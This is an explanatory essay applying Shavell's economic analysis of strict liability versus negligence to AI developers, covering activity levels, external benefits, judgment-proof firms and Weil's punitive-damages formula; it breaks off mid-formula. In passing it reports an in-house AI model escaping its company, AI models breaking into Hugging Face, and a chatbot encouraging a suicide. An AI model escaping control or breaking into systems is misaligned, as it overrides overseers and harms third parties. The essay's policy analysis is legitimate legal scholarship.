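# Strict Liability and Activity Levels: Shavell's Argument Applied to Risky AI Development

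## What negligence and strict liability each control

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money. Its two main rules for accidents are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if they took less than due care, the level of precaution a court requires. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm they cause even if they took due care. Negligence is the usual rule in the United States and Western Europe. American courts keep strict liability mostly for a few activities they class as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

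Whether careful people should pay for the accidents they cause is partly a question of fairness, but the economist Steven Shavell treated it as a question of incentives in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He found that a negligence rule makes people careful but doesn't stop them from doing too much of a risky activity, while strict liability discourages both carelessness and excessive activity. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil and others now use that result to argue that AI developers should pay for the harm they cause even when they were careful. The reasoning is easiest to follow in Shavell's own example, cars.

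### Care and activity

A driver chooses a care level and an activity level, and both affect how many pedestrians get hurt. The care level is how much precaution the driver takes on each trip, such as slowing down near a crossing. The activity level is how much the driver drives, including whether to drive at all.

Extra care is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would do 100 of damage. Its probability is 15% without precautions, 10% with moderate precautions costing 3, and 8% with high precautions costing 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is efficient, even though high care would prevent more accidents. Courts set due care by roughly this comparison. Judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula in 1947, under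 which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the loss times its size. Most judges don't make this calculation explicitly, and Shavell claims only that the results look as if they did.

Suppose a court correctly requires moderate care. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for both care and accidents, and chooses moderate care because it makes the total smallest. Under negligence, an injurer can spend 3 on moderate care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and face expected liability of 15, and so also chooses moderate care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits the economist John Prather Brown with first proving this result, in 1973. If care were all that mattered, the choice of rule would affect who bears the cost of accidents but not how many occur.

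The choice between negligence and strict liability starts to matter for safety once drivers also choose how far to drive. Careful drivers still hit people occasionally, and more miles mean more such accidents. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so they consider only what another trip is worth to them. Under strict liability, they expect to pay for the harm, so they skip trips that are worth less to them than the average harm those trips cause.

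### The model for strangers

Shavell begins with accidents between strangers, meaning victims with no market relationship to the injurer, as opposed to customers or employees. For the moment only the injurer's behaviour affects the risk. Write x for the injurer's care, y for the activity level, and l(x) for the expected harm per unit of activity, which falls as care rises. Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the injurer in money, after the trouble and expense of taking care. Social welfare is then

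a(x, y) − y·l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer gets the benefit a(x, y) and pays y·l(x) in damages on average, so the injurer's net payoff, a(x, y) − y·l(x), equals social welfare. So even a purely self-interested injurer chooses the levels of care and activity that are best for everyone taken together.

Under negligence, an injurer who meets the due care standard pays no damages, so they ignore the second term, and pedestrians bear that harm. With x fixed at the required level, the injurer maximizes a(x, y) alone, adding units of activity until another would be worth nothing to them. They should stop earlier, when another unit is worth exactly l(x), the average harm it causes.

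These results require compensatory damages, meaning damages equal to the harm the victim suffered. The model leaves out punitive damages, which courts add to punish or deter. The injurer must also be able to pay, and the activity must have no external benefit, meaning a gain to outsiders for which nobody pays the injurer. Shavell also assumes that people care only about average gains and losses, not about risk, and that running the legal system costs nothing.

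### A worked example

Suppose an operator can run a risky process up to five times. The runs earn 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2, in that order. A run without care causes expected harm of 10. Care costs 3 a run and cuts the expected harm to 2, for a net saving of 5.

| Run | Earns | Less care (3) | Less care and expected harm (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
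| 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The last column applies to a strictly liable operator, who stops after three runs. Those runs earn 27 and cost 15, so welfare is 12. The middle column applies under negligence, where the operator does a fourth run because it still brings a profit of 1, even though it causes 2 of expected harm. The four runs earn 31 and cost 20, so welfare is 11. With no liability, the operator skips the care and does all five runs, because even the fifth earns something. They earn 33 and cause 50 of expected harm, so welfare is −17.

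In this example, moving from no liability to negligence raises welfare by 28, and moving from negligence to strict liability adds only 1. The size of that second gain depends on how much harm remains when the operator is careful. If the remaining harm falls from 2 to 0.5 per run, the fourth run becomes worth doing, because it earns 4 and costs 3.5 in all, and the two rules give the same result. If instead a careless run does 20 of expected harm and a careful one still does 8, only the first run is worth its full cost of 11. Under strict liability, the operator does only that run, and welfare is 1. Under negligence, the operator takes due care every time but still does the same four runs as before, and welfare is −13. In Shavell's examples, the excess activity matters little for mowing a lawn but a good deal for blasting or for walking dogs of a vicious breed.

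For a business, liability rules affect the level of activity through prices. Shavell uses the example of taxi drivers. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so competition keeps fares down to the cost of driving, and passengers take more rides than they would if fares included the harm to pedestrians. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm per ride, and passengers take fewer rides.

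Polinsky (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, added the number of firms to the comparison, using a model in which each firm's harm depends only on its care. Strict liability and negligence do equally well when the number of firms is fixed, but once new firms can enter, negligence keeps the price too low and too many do. A court can't correct this by examining firms one at a time, because each is taking due care and none is responsible for how many others there are.

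### What courts examine

Much of this difference would disappear if courts included activity levels in due care and held people negligent for driving too much. They rarely do, because a court would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which depends on what the driving was worth to them, and then establish how many miles they actually drove. Care is easier to judge. As Shavell points out, a judge can say with fair confidence that a dog that tends to snap should be on a leash. It is harder to determine how many walks the dog should have had, or how many it did have before it bit someone.

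The law professor Richard Posner had already sketched the distinction between care and activity in *Strict Liability* (1973). Levmore (2019), in *Richard Posner, the Decline of the Common Law, and the Negligence Principle*, credits Posner with explaining why courts ignore activity levels, an explanation that others later formalised. Shavell called Posner's textbook treatment the clearest he knew and described his own article as building on it.

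In a concluding comment, Shavell extends his argument beyond activity levels. The argument applies to activity only because courts leave it out of due care, and under negligence injurers will tend to choose badly on anything else that courts leave out. His example, for which he cites Posner, is research into safety technology. If due care doesn't cover how much of this research a firm does, the firm will do too little. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes a construction firm with an old crane. The firm might buy a safer one under strict liability, since it pays for any crane accident, but keep the old one under negligence, knowing that a plaintiff would struggle to prove a clear need for a replacement.

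Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, proposes to call "care" whatever precautions courts examine when they decide on negligence, and "activity" whatever precautions they leave out. He defines the terms this way because any precaution can also be described as a reduction in a risky activity. For example, a man cycling home from work can take a long, safe cycle track or a short, dangerous road. Using the road less often reduces a risky activity, but it is also a precaution that takes him more time. Examining a precaution costs money, so courts should leave out those that are expensive to check and prevent little harm.

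Courts do move the line between care and activity level. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American doctrine, merely using a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent, however well one drives, unless the route is very useful. Gilles (1992) argued in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* that American negligence law regulates activity considerably more than scholars had recognised. Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, doubts that economic theory can determine where the line belongs. In the 1947 case that produced Hand's formula, a barge came loose, drifted into another ship's propeller and sank. Hand considered whether the owner should have kept a watchman on board. He could also have asked whether the builders should have designed a barge that didn't leak after a collision, or whether the other ship could have got out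 of the way. Who pays can depend on which of these questions the court considers.

Strict liability therefore has an advantage over negligence only for decisions that courts can't or won't review. If a judge can competently decide that a firm should not have run a process at all, negligence covers that decision too.

### Raising the standard of due care

A court that can apply only negligence can still discourage an activity indirectly, by requiring more care than would otherwise be efficient. Shavell showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best due care standard is higher than the efficient level of care. The extra care is wasteful for each unit of activity, but it makes each unit more expensive, so people do less of the activity.

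In the five-run example, suppose a further precaution costs 1.25 per run and reduces the remaining expected harm from 2 to 1. The precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. If a court requires it anyway, care costs 4.25 per run, the fourth run is no longer profitable, and the operator stops at three. Welfare is then 11.25, compared with 11 under the ordinary standard and 12 under strict liability.

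Polinsky reached the same conclusion for an industry and worked out how high a court can set the standard of care before firms stop meeting it. Firms will ignore the standard if meeting it costs more than taking efficient care and paying the damages that still result (5 a run in the example). If meeting the standard costs exactly that much, the price and the number of firms are the same as under strict liability. In some cases this is the best standard available, although firms then take too much care.

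Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, argue that parties sometimes limit their activity strategically. For example, a precaution might cost a flat 100 and reduce expected harm by 30 for each unit of activity. A court would require it from the fourth unit on, when it prevents more harm than it costs, so an operator may stop at three units to avoid the expense.

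### When victims can change what they do

So far, we have assumed that pedestrians have no choices to make. When they do, strict liability alone gives them no financial reason to look before crossing, because the driver pays regardless. Courts therefore add a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims who took less than due care recover nothing. Negligence and strict liability with this defence both lead drivers and pedestrians to take care, but neither rule leads both groups to the right amount of activity. People drive too much under negligence, and they walk too much under strict liability with the defence because the driver pays when a careful pedestrian is hurt.

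Shavell also illustrates this with numbers. When drivers and pedestrians are both out, care costs the drivers 3 and the pedestrians 2, and expected harm is 6. If only one group is out, there are no accidents and nobody needs to take care. When driving is worth 35 and walking 8, the total is highest, at 35, if the pedestrians stay at home. Under strict liability they go out, because 8 exceeds the 2 they spend on care, and the total falls to 32. When driving is worth 8 and walking 25, the total is highest, at 25, if the drivers stay at home. Under negligence they go out, because 8 exceeds the 3 they spend on care, and the total falls to 22.

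Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the victim's losses and the care each side took can be fully efficient. Suppose the rule makes drivers pay some share of the expected harm. Drivers choose the right number of miles only if they pay for all the harm, while pedestrians do so only if drivers pay nothing and pedestrians bear all the harm themselves. As long as there is any harm, no payment can meet both conditions. A tax on driving alongside the negligence rule would solve the problem. So would a scheme Shavell later described, in which injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses.

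If liability rules are the only tool available, strict liability (with the defence) is better when it is more important to restrain injurers' activity than victims', and negligence is better in the opposite case. Shavell credits Posner with essentially this reasoning, and thinks it helps to explain why courts apply strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals. The owner of a tiger is doing something unusual and dangerous, while the neighbours are living ordinary lives next door. Collisions between cars are a harder case because, as Levmore notes, making one driver strictly liable reduces the other's incentive to drive less.

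### When the victims are customers

The case for strict liability is also weaker when the victims bought the product. A restaurant with a clean kitchen will still occasionally give a diner food poisoning. Under negligence, the restaurant owes nothing for that harm, so the price of a meal doesn't include it. But the diners bear the loss themselves, so if they know the risk, they will take it into account and eat out the right amount. If they underestimate the risk, they will eat out too much. Under strict liability, the price includes the risk, so diners eat out the right amount whatever they believe about it.

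Shavell sets out the results by what customers know, for cases where only the seller's care affects the risk:

| Customers' knowledge | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know each seller's risk | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| Know only the average risk | efficient | efficient | inefficient |
| Misjudge the average risk | efficient | inefficient | inefficient |

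The right-hand column depends on whether customers can tell sellers apart. If they can, they avoid dirty restaurants, so restaurants stay clean even without the threat of lawsuits. If they know only how risky restaurants are on average, a clean restaurant can't charge more than a dirty one, so no restaurant has a reason to pay for cleanliness.

The same reasoning applies to employees as to customers, except that the risk affects wages instead of prices. The comparison favors negligence more when the product is durable. The owner of a power mower, for example, decides how often to use it. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for accidents to careful owners, so they mow too often. Under negligence, owners who know the risk bear it themselves and mow less. Strangers have no such bargain with the injurer, so even if a pedestrian knows exactly how dangerous taxis are, that knowledge doesn't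 affect the fare.

Shavell conceded that his theory doesn't explain why negligence is the usual rule, since he found strict liability better at least as often as not. He thought the reason might be factors outside his model, such as how the rules divide risk, how easy they are to apply, and above all what it costs society when more people can sue.

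## Checking whether the argument holds for AI development

Shavell's argument favors strict liability only if courts ignore the activity level when they judge due care, and it assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the activity. Both points are disputed for AI. To judge them, we first have to know what an AI developer's activity level is.

### What counts as activity

A driver's activity level is roughly the number of miles driven, while an AI developer's covers how many models it trains, how capable it makes them, which ones it releases, how many copies it runs, and how much it uses them in-house. Care is whatever the developer does to make each of those steps safer.

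| Stage | Activity level | Care level |
|---|---|---|
| Training | how many models, how capable, how soon after the last | testing for dangerous abilities, guarding the model against theft |
| Internal use | how many copies work inside the company, and on what | monitoring them, limiting which systems they can reach |
| Release | whether to release the model, and to whom | training it to refuse dangerous requests |
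| Operation | how many copies run for customers | watching for misuse, fixing faults |

Internal use is the least visible of these. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes how the leading companies run their most powerful models in-house, mainly to speed up AI research, and notes that one such model has already escaped and caused mischief outside its company. The victims of an escape are strangers to the company, whereas a chatbot's users are customers who can switch to a competitor, as Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). So the case for strict liability is stronger when an AI system steals a stranger's identity than when it gives a paying user bad advice.

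The pace of progress needs an addition to Shavell's model, which treats every unit of activity as equally dangerous. A driver's hundredth mile is about as risky as the first, but a developer's next model may be much more dangerous than its last. Write k for how capable the model is, so that expected harm per unit becomes l(x, k) and social welfare becomes

a(x, y, k) − y·l(x, k)

Under strict liability, the developer's payoff still equals social welfare, so the developer also has a reason to choose the level of capability that is best for society. Under negligence, the developer has a reason to build a less capable model, or to wait, only if courts treat that as part of due care.

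Some decisions are hard to classify as either care or activity. Anthropic released one powerful model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely. Delaying the wider release reduces activity for a while, but it is also a precaution, because it gives the early users time to fix weaknesses in their systems. Under Dari Mattiacci's definition, the delay counts as care if courts examine it and as activity otherwise.

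### Whether courts already review the decision to train or release

Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all, given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe. Similarly, when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done.

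In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard testing before it releases a model, although its engineers know that the safeguards probably won't hold. Someone bypasses them and uses the model to run a massive scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing. The responsible decision might have been to hold the model back until safety techniques improved, but to prove negligence, a plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the company failed to take.

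Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes negligence. Releasing a model that remains dangerous after every known precaution can count as too much activity, but it can also count as carelessness in the business of releasing models, which he finds the more natural description. He cites Gilles for the point that many risky decisions fit either label.

He also has cases in which judges treated a whole activity as something a defendant might have to give up. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman whom a cricket ball hit outside the ground, the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. (The cricket club won,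 because balls so seldom left the ground.)

Courts dismiss some claims of this sort, but Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms. People accept that others drive for pleasure and that this occasionally kills someone, but not that a company may release a dangerous AI system because nobody knows how to make it safer. Jurors also wouldn't hear much about the difference between care and activity. Under California's standard instruction, they just consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

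These arguments work best for a decision that was plainly wrong. In an extreme case, such as a drug that nobody should take, a court can condemn the product without knowing exactly what it was worth to the manufacturer. Most AI models are useful to many people, so disputes will more often be about whether a company trained one model too many, or released it six months too soon. In the five-run example, the fourth run earned 4 and cost 5 in care and expected harm. To call that run negligent, a court would need a good estimate of both figures. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly decide whether a product's remaining risk makes it unreasonable to sell. But Shavell quotes a commentary in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the newer summary of American doctrine, that describes negligence claims against an entire activity as uncommon.

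Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had defended themselves by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented what their model did, and found none. The developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. After the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI, for example, the company answered that the chatbot had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health. This evidence against Weil is weaker than it looks, because he expects the reasonable-precautions defence to succeed. We would learn more from a case in which the precautions were good and the plaintiff argued that the company should still not have released the model.

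The choice between negligence and strict liability may matter less for obvious malfunctions. If a model encourages a user's suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. He would also consider making the company prove that it had been careful. A plaintiff would then win many of the same cases as under strict liability, though a developer with good evidence of care could still avoid liability.

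Shavell's point that negligence leads to too little safety research applies to AI too. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a duty of reasonable care would only make developers adopt existing safety practices, while strict liability would also give them an incentive to invent better ones. A court can more easily question a company's decision to release a model than its failure to discover a technique that nobody has discovered yet.

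### When outsiders benefit

Suppose each run in the five-run example also brings outsiders a benefit of 2, for which nobody pays the operator. The fourth run is now worth doing, because it earns 4 and gives outsiders 2, against costs of 5. The operator still does four runs under negligence, which gives welfare of 19, and three under strict liability, which gives 18.

A subsidy of 2 per run corrects this. The strictly liable operator then does the fourth run, and welfare rises to 19. The subsidy itself doesn't count as a gain or a loss, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the operator. Under negligence, the same subsidy would lead the operator to do a fifth run, and welfare would fall to 18.

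The comparison depends on how large the benefit is:

| External benefit per run | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with an equal subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| 4 | 27 | 24 | 28 |

When the benefit is 2, negligence gives the best possible result only because the harm that remains after due care is also 2. The operator ignores both, and they cancel out. Shavell points out that this would be a coincidence. When the benefit is 4, even negligence leads to too few runs.

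Without a subsidy, a strictly liable operator ignores the external benefit of each run. A careful operator under negligence ignores both that benefit and the harm that remains despite care, and so misjudges the social value of each run by the difference between them. If the value of each extra run falls by a steady amount, strict liability does better as long as the benefit is less than half the remaining harm. In the example, the two rules tie when the benefit is 1. For AI development, any figures for the benefit and the remaining harm would be guesses.

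Ramakrishnan thinks the benefits are large, because AI models are a general-purpose technology like the internet, and much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal from it. Under strict liability for every misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though teaching people to program is useful and there was no fault in the teaching. Developers might also avoid whole markets. Some users of consumer chatbots have mental illnesses, so a company might sell to businesses instead, even if the public would gain more from the chatbot.

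One answer is that a business should close if it can't pay for the harm it does. Ramakrishnan replies that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, although they did society far more good than harm.

Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This claim holds if the developer gets paid for the benefits, but the fourth run shows that it can fail when outsiders get some of them for free. Weil accepts that AI may have external benefits and would reward them directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, as Shavell also recommends. Weil considers it a poor substitute to excuse developers from paying for harm. Doing so amounts to a subsidy equal to the harm they don't pay for, so among equally useful developers, the most dangerous receives the most.

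Ramakrishnan objects that grants don't affect what a model does for a particular user. Suppose a developer earns 1 by answering a request for computer code. Others gain 3 from the answer, and the chance that someone will misuse it creates an expected harm of 2. Answering adds 2 to welfare, but a strictly liable developer would lose 1, so it will train the model to refuse. A grant for developing AI doesn't change that, whatever its size. The government would have to pay the developer more than 1 for each such answer, which would require knowing which answers to subsidize. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will set up such a scheme, or that officials could run it well.

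This objection is convincing for individual answers, which number in the millions and differ in value. It is less convincing for decisions about whether to train another model or how widely to use one in-house, because there are far fewer of them and a funding agency could review each one. A court applying negligence also needs information, since it can't decide whether an answer was justified without some idea of its benefits. But it has to consider only the answers that led to lawsuits, and only after the fact.

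Ramakrishnan concedes that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make developers too cautious under negligence as well. He proposes that judges dismiss more of these claims early, for instance by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. That would protect useful services, but it is in tension with his claim that negligence already covers the decision to release, because no jury considers whether the release was reasonable when a judge dismisses a case on this ground.

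Negligence can also discourage useful activity on its own, as *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* showed with a precaution whose cost is fixed. Many AI safeguards have largely fixed costs. A system for detecting misuse may cost nearly as much to build for a thousand customers as for a million. If courts required it only for widely used models, a developer might keep a release small to avoid the expense. Grady, in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, agrees that negligence can lead to too little activity but disagrees about how. The effect is probably minor for the largest AI companies, which have strong commercial reasons to grow.

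### Whether courts could apply strict liability without a new statute

The Restatement (Third) applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which it defines by two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The older Restatement (Second) treated common usage as only one of six factors for the court to weigh.

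Courts interpret "common" broadly. Driving and hunting qualify because so many people do them. A single company's gas pipelines can also qualify if they run throughout a town. Shavell lists rulings that classed operating a dam, spraying pesticides and displaying fireworks as common, although courts have ruled inconsistently on some of these.

Shavell accepts the condition about danger, because strict liability can't prevent much harm if careful people cause hardly any. He thinks the condition about common usage is a mistake. If strict liability would lead a blasting firm to train its workers better, it would do so whether the firm was the only one in the state or one of hundreds. Exempting common activities also gives up the benefit of strict liability where it would be largest. If keeping poisonous snakes is as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists, exempting the few snake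 owners would do less damage than exempting all drivers.

The condition's legal origins are also weak. Shavell argues that the advisers who wrote the first Restatement in 1938 invented it instead of summarising existing law. He looked for an equivalent in many other countries and found none. In France, the leading decision on strict liability, from 1930, concerned a delivery truck that hit a girl.

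Shavell's argument assumes that the harm one person does doesn't depend on how many others do the same thing, which may not be true of AI. If ten models can already find the same weaknesses in software, an eleventh adds little to what attackers can do, and it may help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread like this, and argues that strict liability will become less attractive as they do. But a court could take this into account by asking how much harm the eleventh model adds, without exempting every common activity from strict liability.

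Training the most advanced models is currently rare. Weil argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is clearly not in common usage, because few companies can afford the computing power, and that the main dispute is whether the risk stays highly significant despite reasonable care. He believes it does. He was replying to critics who had written that even he thought advanced AI very unlikely to meet the legal definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. He did concede that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would change doctrine substantially, and that courts probably wouldn't do so by applying existing rules mechanically.

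The critics argue that blasting and wild animals were visibly dangerous because they had already hurt people, and experts and the public agreed about the risk. An AI catastrophe, they say, has not yet happened, and there is no such agreement about its risk. By contrast, Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that this uncertainty is a reason to apply strict liability to AI, since even its creators admit that they don't know what it can do.

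By July 2026, Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* could cite actual incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face. ("Ultrahazardous" is another name for abnormally dangerous.) Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, starts from developers' public statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that the safeguards are imperfect. Some danger to digital infrastructure therefore remains however careful everyone is, just as a careful blasting crew can't be sure where every piece of debris will land. He suggests that a victim might be able to recover the full loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it.

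Porcaro doesn't think such a case would be easy to win, because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage. Stolen data and lost money are not physical harm, so many of the incidents that make his argument timely fit the doctrine badly. An attack that cut off a hospital's power would fit it much better.

Another obstacle is that courts have generally applied strict liability to users of dangerous things, not sellers. In gun cases, for example, they have reasoned that the danger comes from misuse, not the sale. Ramakrishnan thinks this would protect a developer whose customer misuses a model. It should matter less when the developer uses the model itself. If a company's own model escaped and damaged someone's property, the company would be more like the owner of an escaped tiger than a gun seller.

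A legislature could remove these obstacles by declaring certain AI activities abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill that would do this. But a law aimed at dangerous abilities has to define them. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid unaided, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. He sees different amounts of risk but no natural boundary, and concludes that drawing the line would take the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence already requires. Under a statute, though, the legislature would do that weighing in advance for a whole class of models, so juries would not have to repeat it after each accident.

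## Setting damages when the harm could exceed what a company can pay

Strict liability makes a company consider the harm it might cause, but only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $5 billion loses the same $5 billion whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gave the first formal model of how such injurers behave.

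### When assets are smaller than the harm

Suppose an accident in the five-run example causes 200 of harm, and each run has a 5% chance of an accident without care and a 1% chance with care. Expected harm per run is still 10 without care and 2 with care. The table treats each run separately and shows what happens as the operator's assets shrink.

| Assets | Strict liability | Welfare | Negligence | Welfare |
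|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 careful runs | 12 | 4 careful runs | 11 |
| 80 | 4 careful runs | 11 | 4 careful runs | 11 |
| 70 | 4 careless runs | −9 | 4 careful runs | 11 |
| 50 | 4 careless runs | −9 | 4 careless runs | −9 |
| 20 | 5 careless runs | −17 | 5 careless runs | −17 |

A strictly liable operator with assets of 80 expects to pay only 0.8 in damages for each careful run, instead of 2. The fourth run becomes profitable again, so strict liability no longer restrains activity any better than negligence does. If the operator's assets are only 70, strict liability also fails to induce care. Care costs 3 a run but saves the operator only 2.8, because it makes the loss of 70 four percentage points less likely. Under negligence, the same operator would still take care, because a careful operator owes nothing, which saves 3.5 a run in expected damages.

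Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of damage, and can reduce the risk by spending more on safety. The costs and risks in the table below are his, and the last two columns follow from them if the developer cares only about money.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm |
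|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are best for society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to go further. It does if a court requires the advanced measures, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic ones. But if the court requires the comprehensive measures, the developer does better to ignore the standard, stay with the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Negligence can therefore work with a larger gap between assets and harm than strict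 liability can, but it also fails when the gap is large enough.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a developer's lawyers can tell its executives that testing and safeguards offer some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability they can't make that argument, so decisions within the company may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about such risks.

### How firms responded to liability for hazardous waste

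A large company can also limit what it might have to pay by moving dangerous work to a smaller one. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. The plant contaminated its surroundings, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the firm $3.8 million, but the firm was by then worth $32 and never paid.

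Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy. They studied where small firms entered between 1967 and 1980, when companies became more exposed to claims from workers who fell ill years after handling dangerous substances. They found that many small firms entered the industries with the most potential liability, and concluded that larger companies were probably shedding their riskiest work.

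*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compares strict liability with negligence across American states, which have their own laws on who pays to clean up hazardous waste. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin used reports to the EPA to count the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state each year from 1987 to 1995, and found an average of about 13 per state per year.

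Alberini and Austin estimated that a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a comparable state with negligence. States with many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so they adjusted for this by predicting from past spills and other features which states would adopt the rule. Before that adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it.

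The results by firm size were less encouraging. In states with strict liability, 1% more small plants (fewer than 20 employees) was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. In states with negligence, 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, and the number of small plants made no clear difference. Alberini and Austin took this as a sign that strict liability had pushed risky production into small firms. In the published version, Alberini and Austin (2002) were more cautious, saying that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but that strict liability had not necessarily increased the number of small firms. They also had no data on firms' assets, so they used the number of employees instead.

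These results suggest that strict liability can reduce harm overall even when some firms escape it. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, since a large firm could have paid for most of the spills. Training an advanced model costs so much that an AI developer would struggle to hand the work to a tiny firm, but it could license the finished model to small companies that run it for customers. Whether this protects the developer depends on who else the victims can sue. Many American states let a victim collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

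### Charging for harm that escapes liability

Courts can already charge an injurer more than the harm in a particular case by awarding punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If a company causes $100,000 of harm and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, damages should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. The company then pays an average of $100,000 each time it causes such harm.

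This reasoning applies regardless of how well the company behaved. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts have no good economic reason to reserve punitive damages for morally reprehensible conduct, but American courts generally require malice or recklessness to award them.

Polinsky and Shavell's rule doesn't directly help with a catastrophe, because raising the bill from $1 trillion to $4 trillion changes nothing if the company can't pay $1 trillion. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, in a different lawsuit. He uses "uninsurable risk" to mean the risk of a harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A "warning shot" is a smaller harm that reveals such a risk. When an AI system causes one, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

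This departs from the view that punitive damages should not depend on potential harm, which *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* describes as the usual one among economists. Normally there is no need to charge an injurer for harm that didn't happen, because the injurer will pay if it does happen, but with an uninsurable risk that later payment is never made.

The line between insurable and uninsurable harm is uncertain. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, though his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that could show it had more insurance.

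### Weil's formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning the probability of each possible catastrophe times its size, added up. The jury estimates it as a reasonable developer would have done when it trained or released the system.
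- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that is small enough to be payable. CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share of the payable harm.
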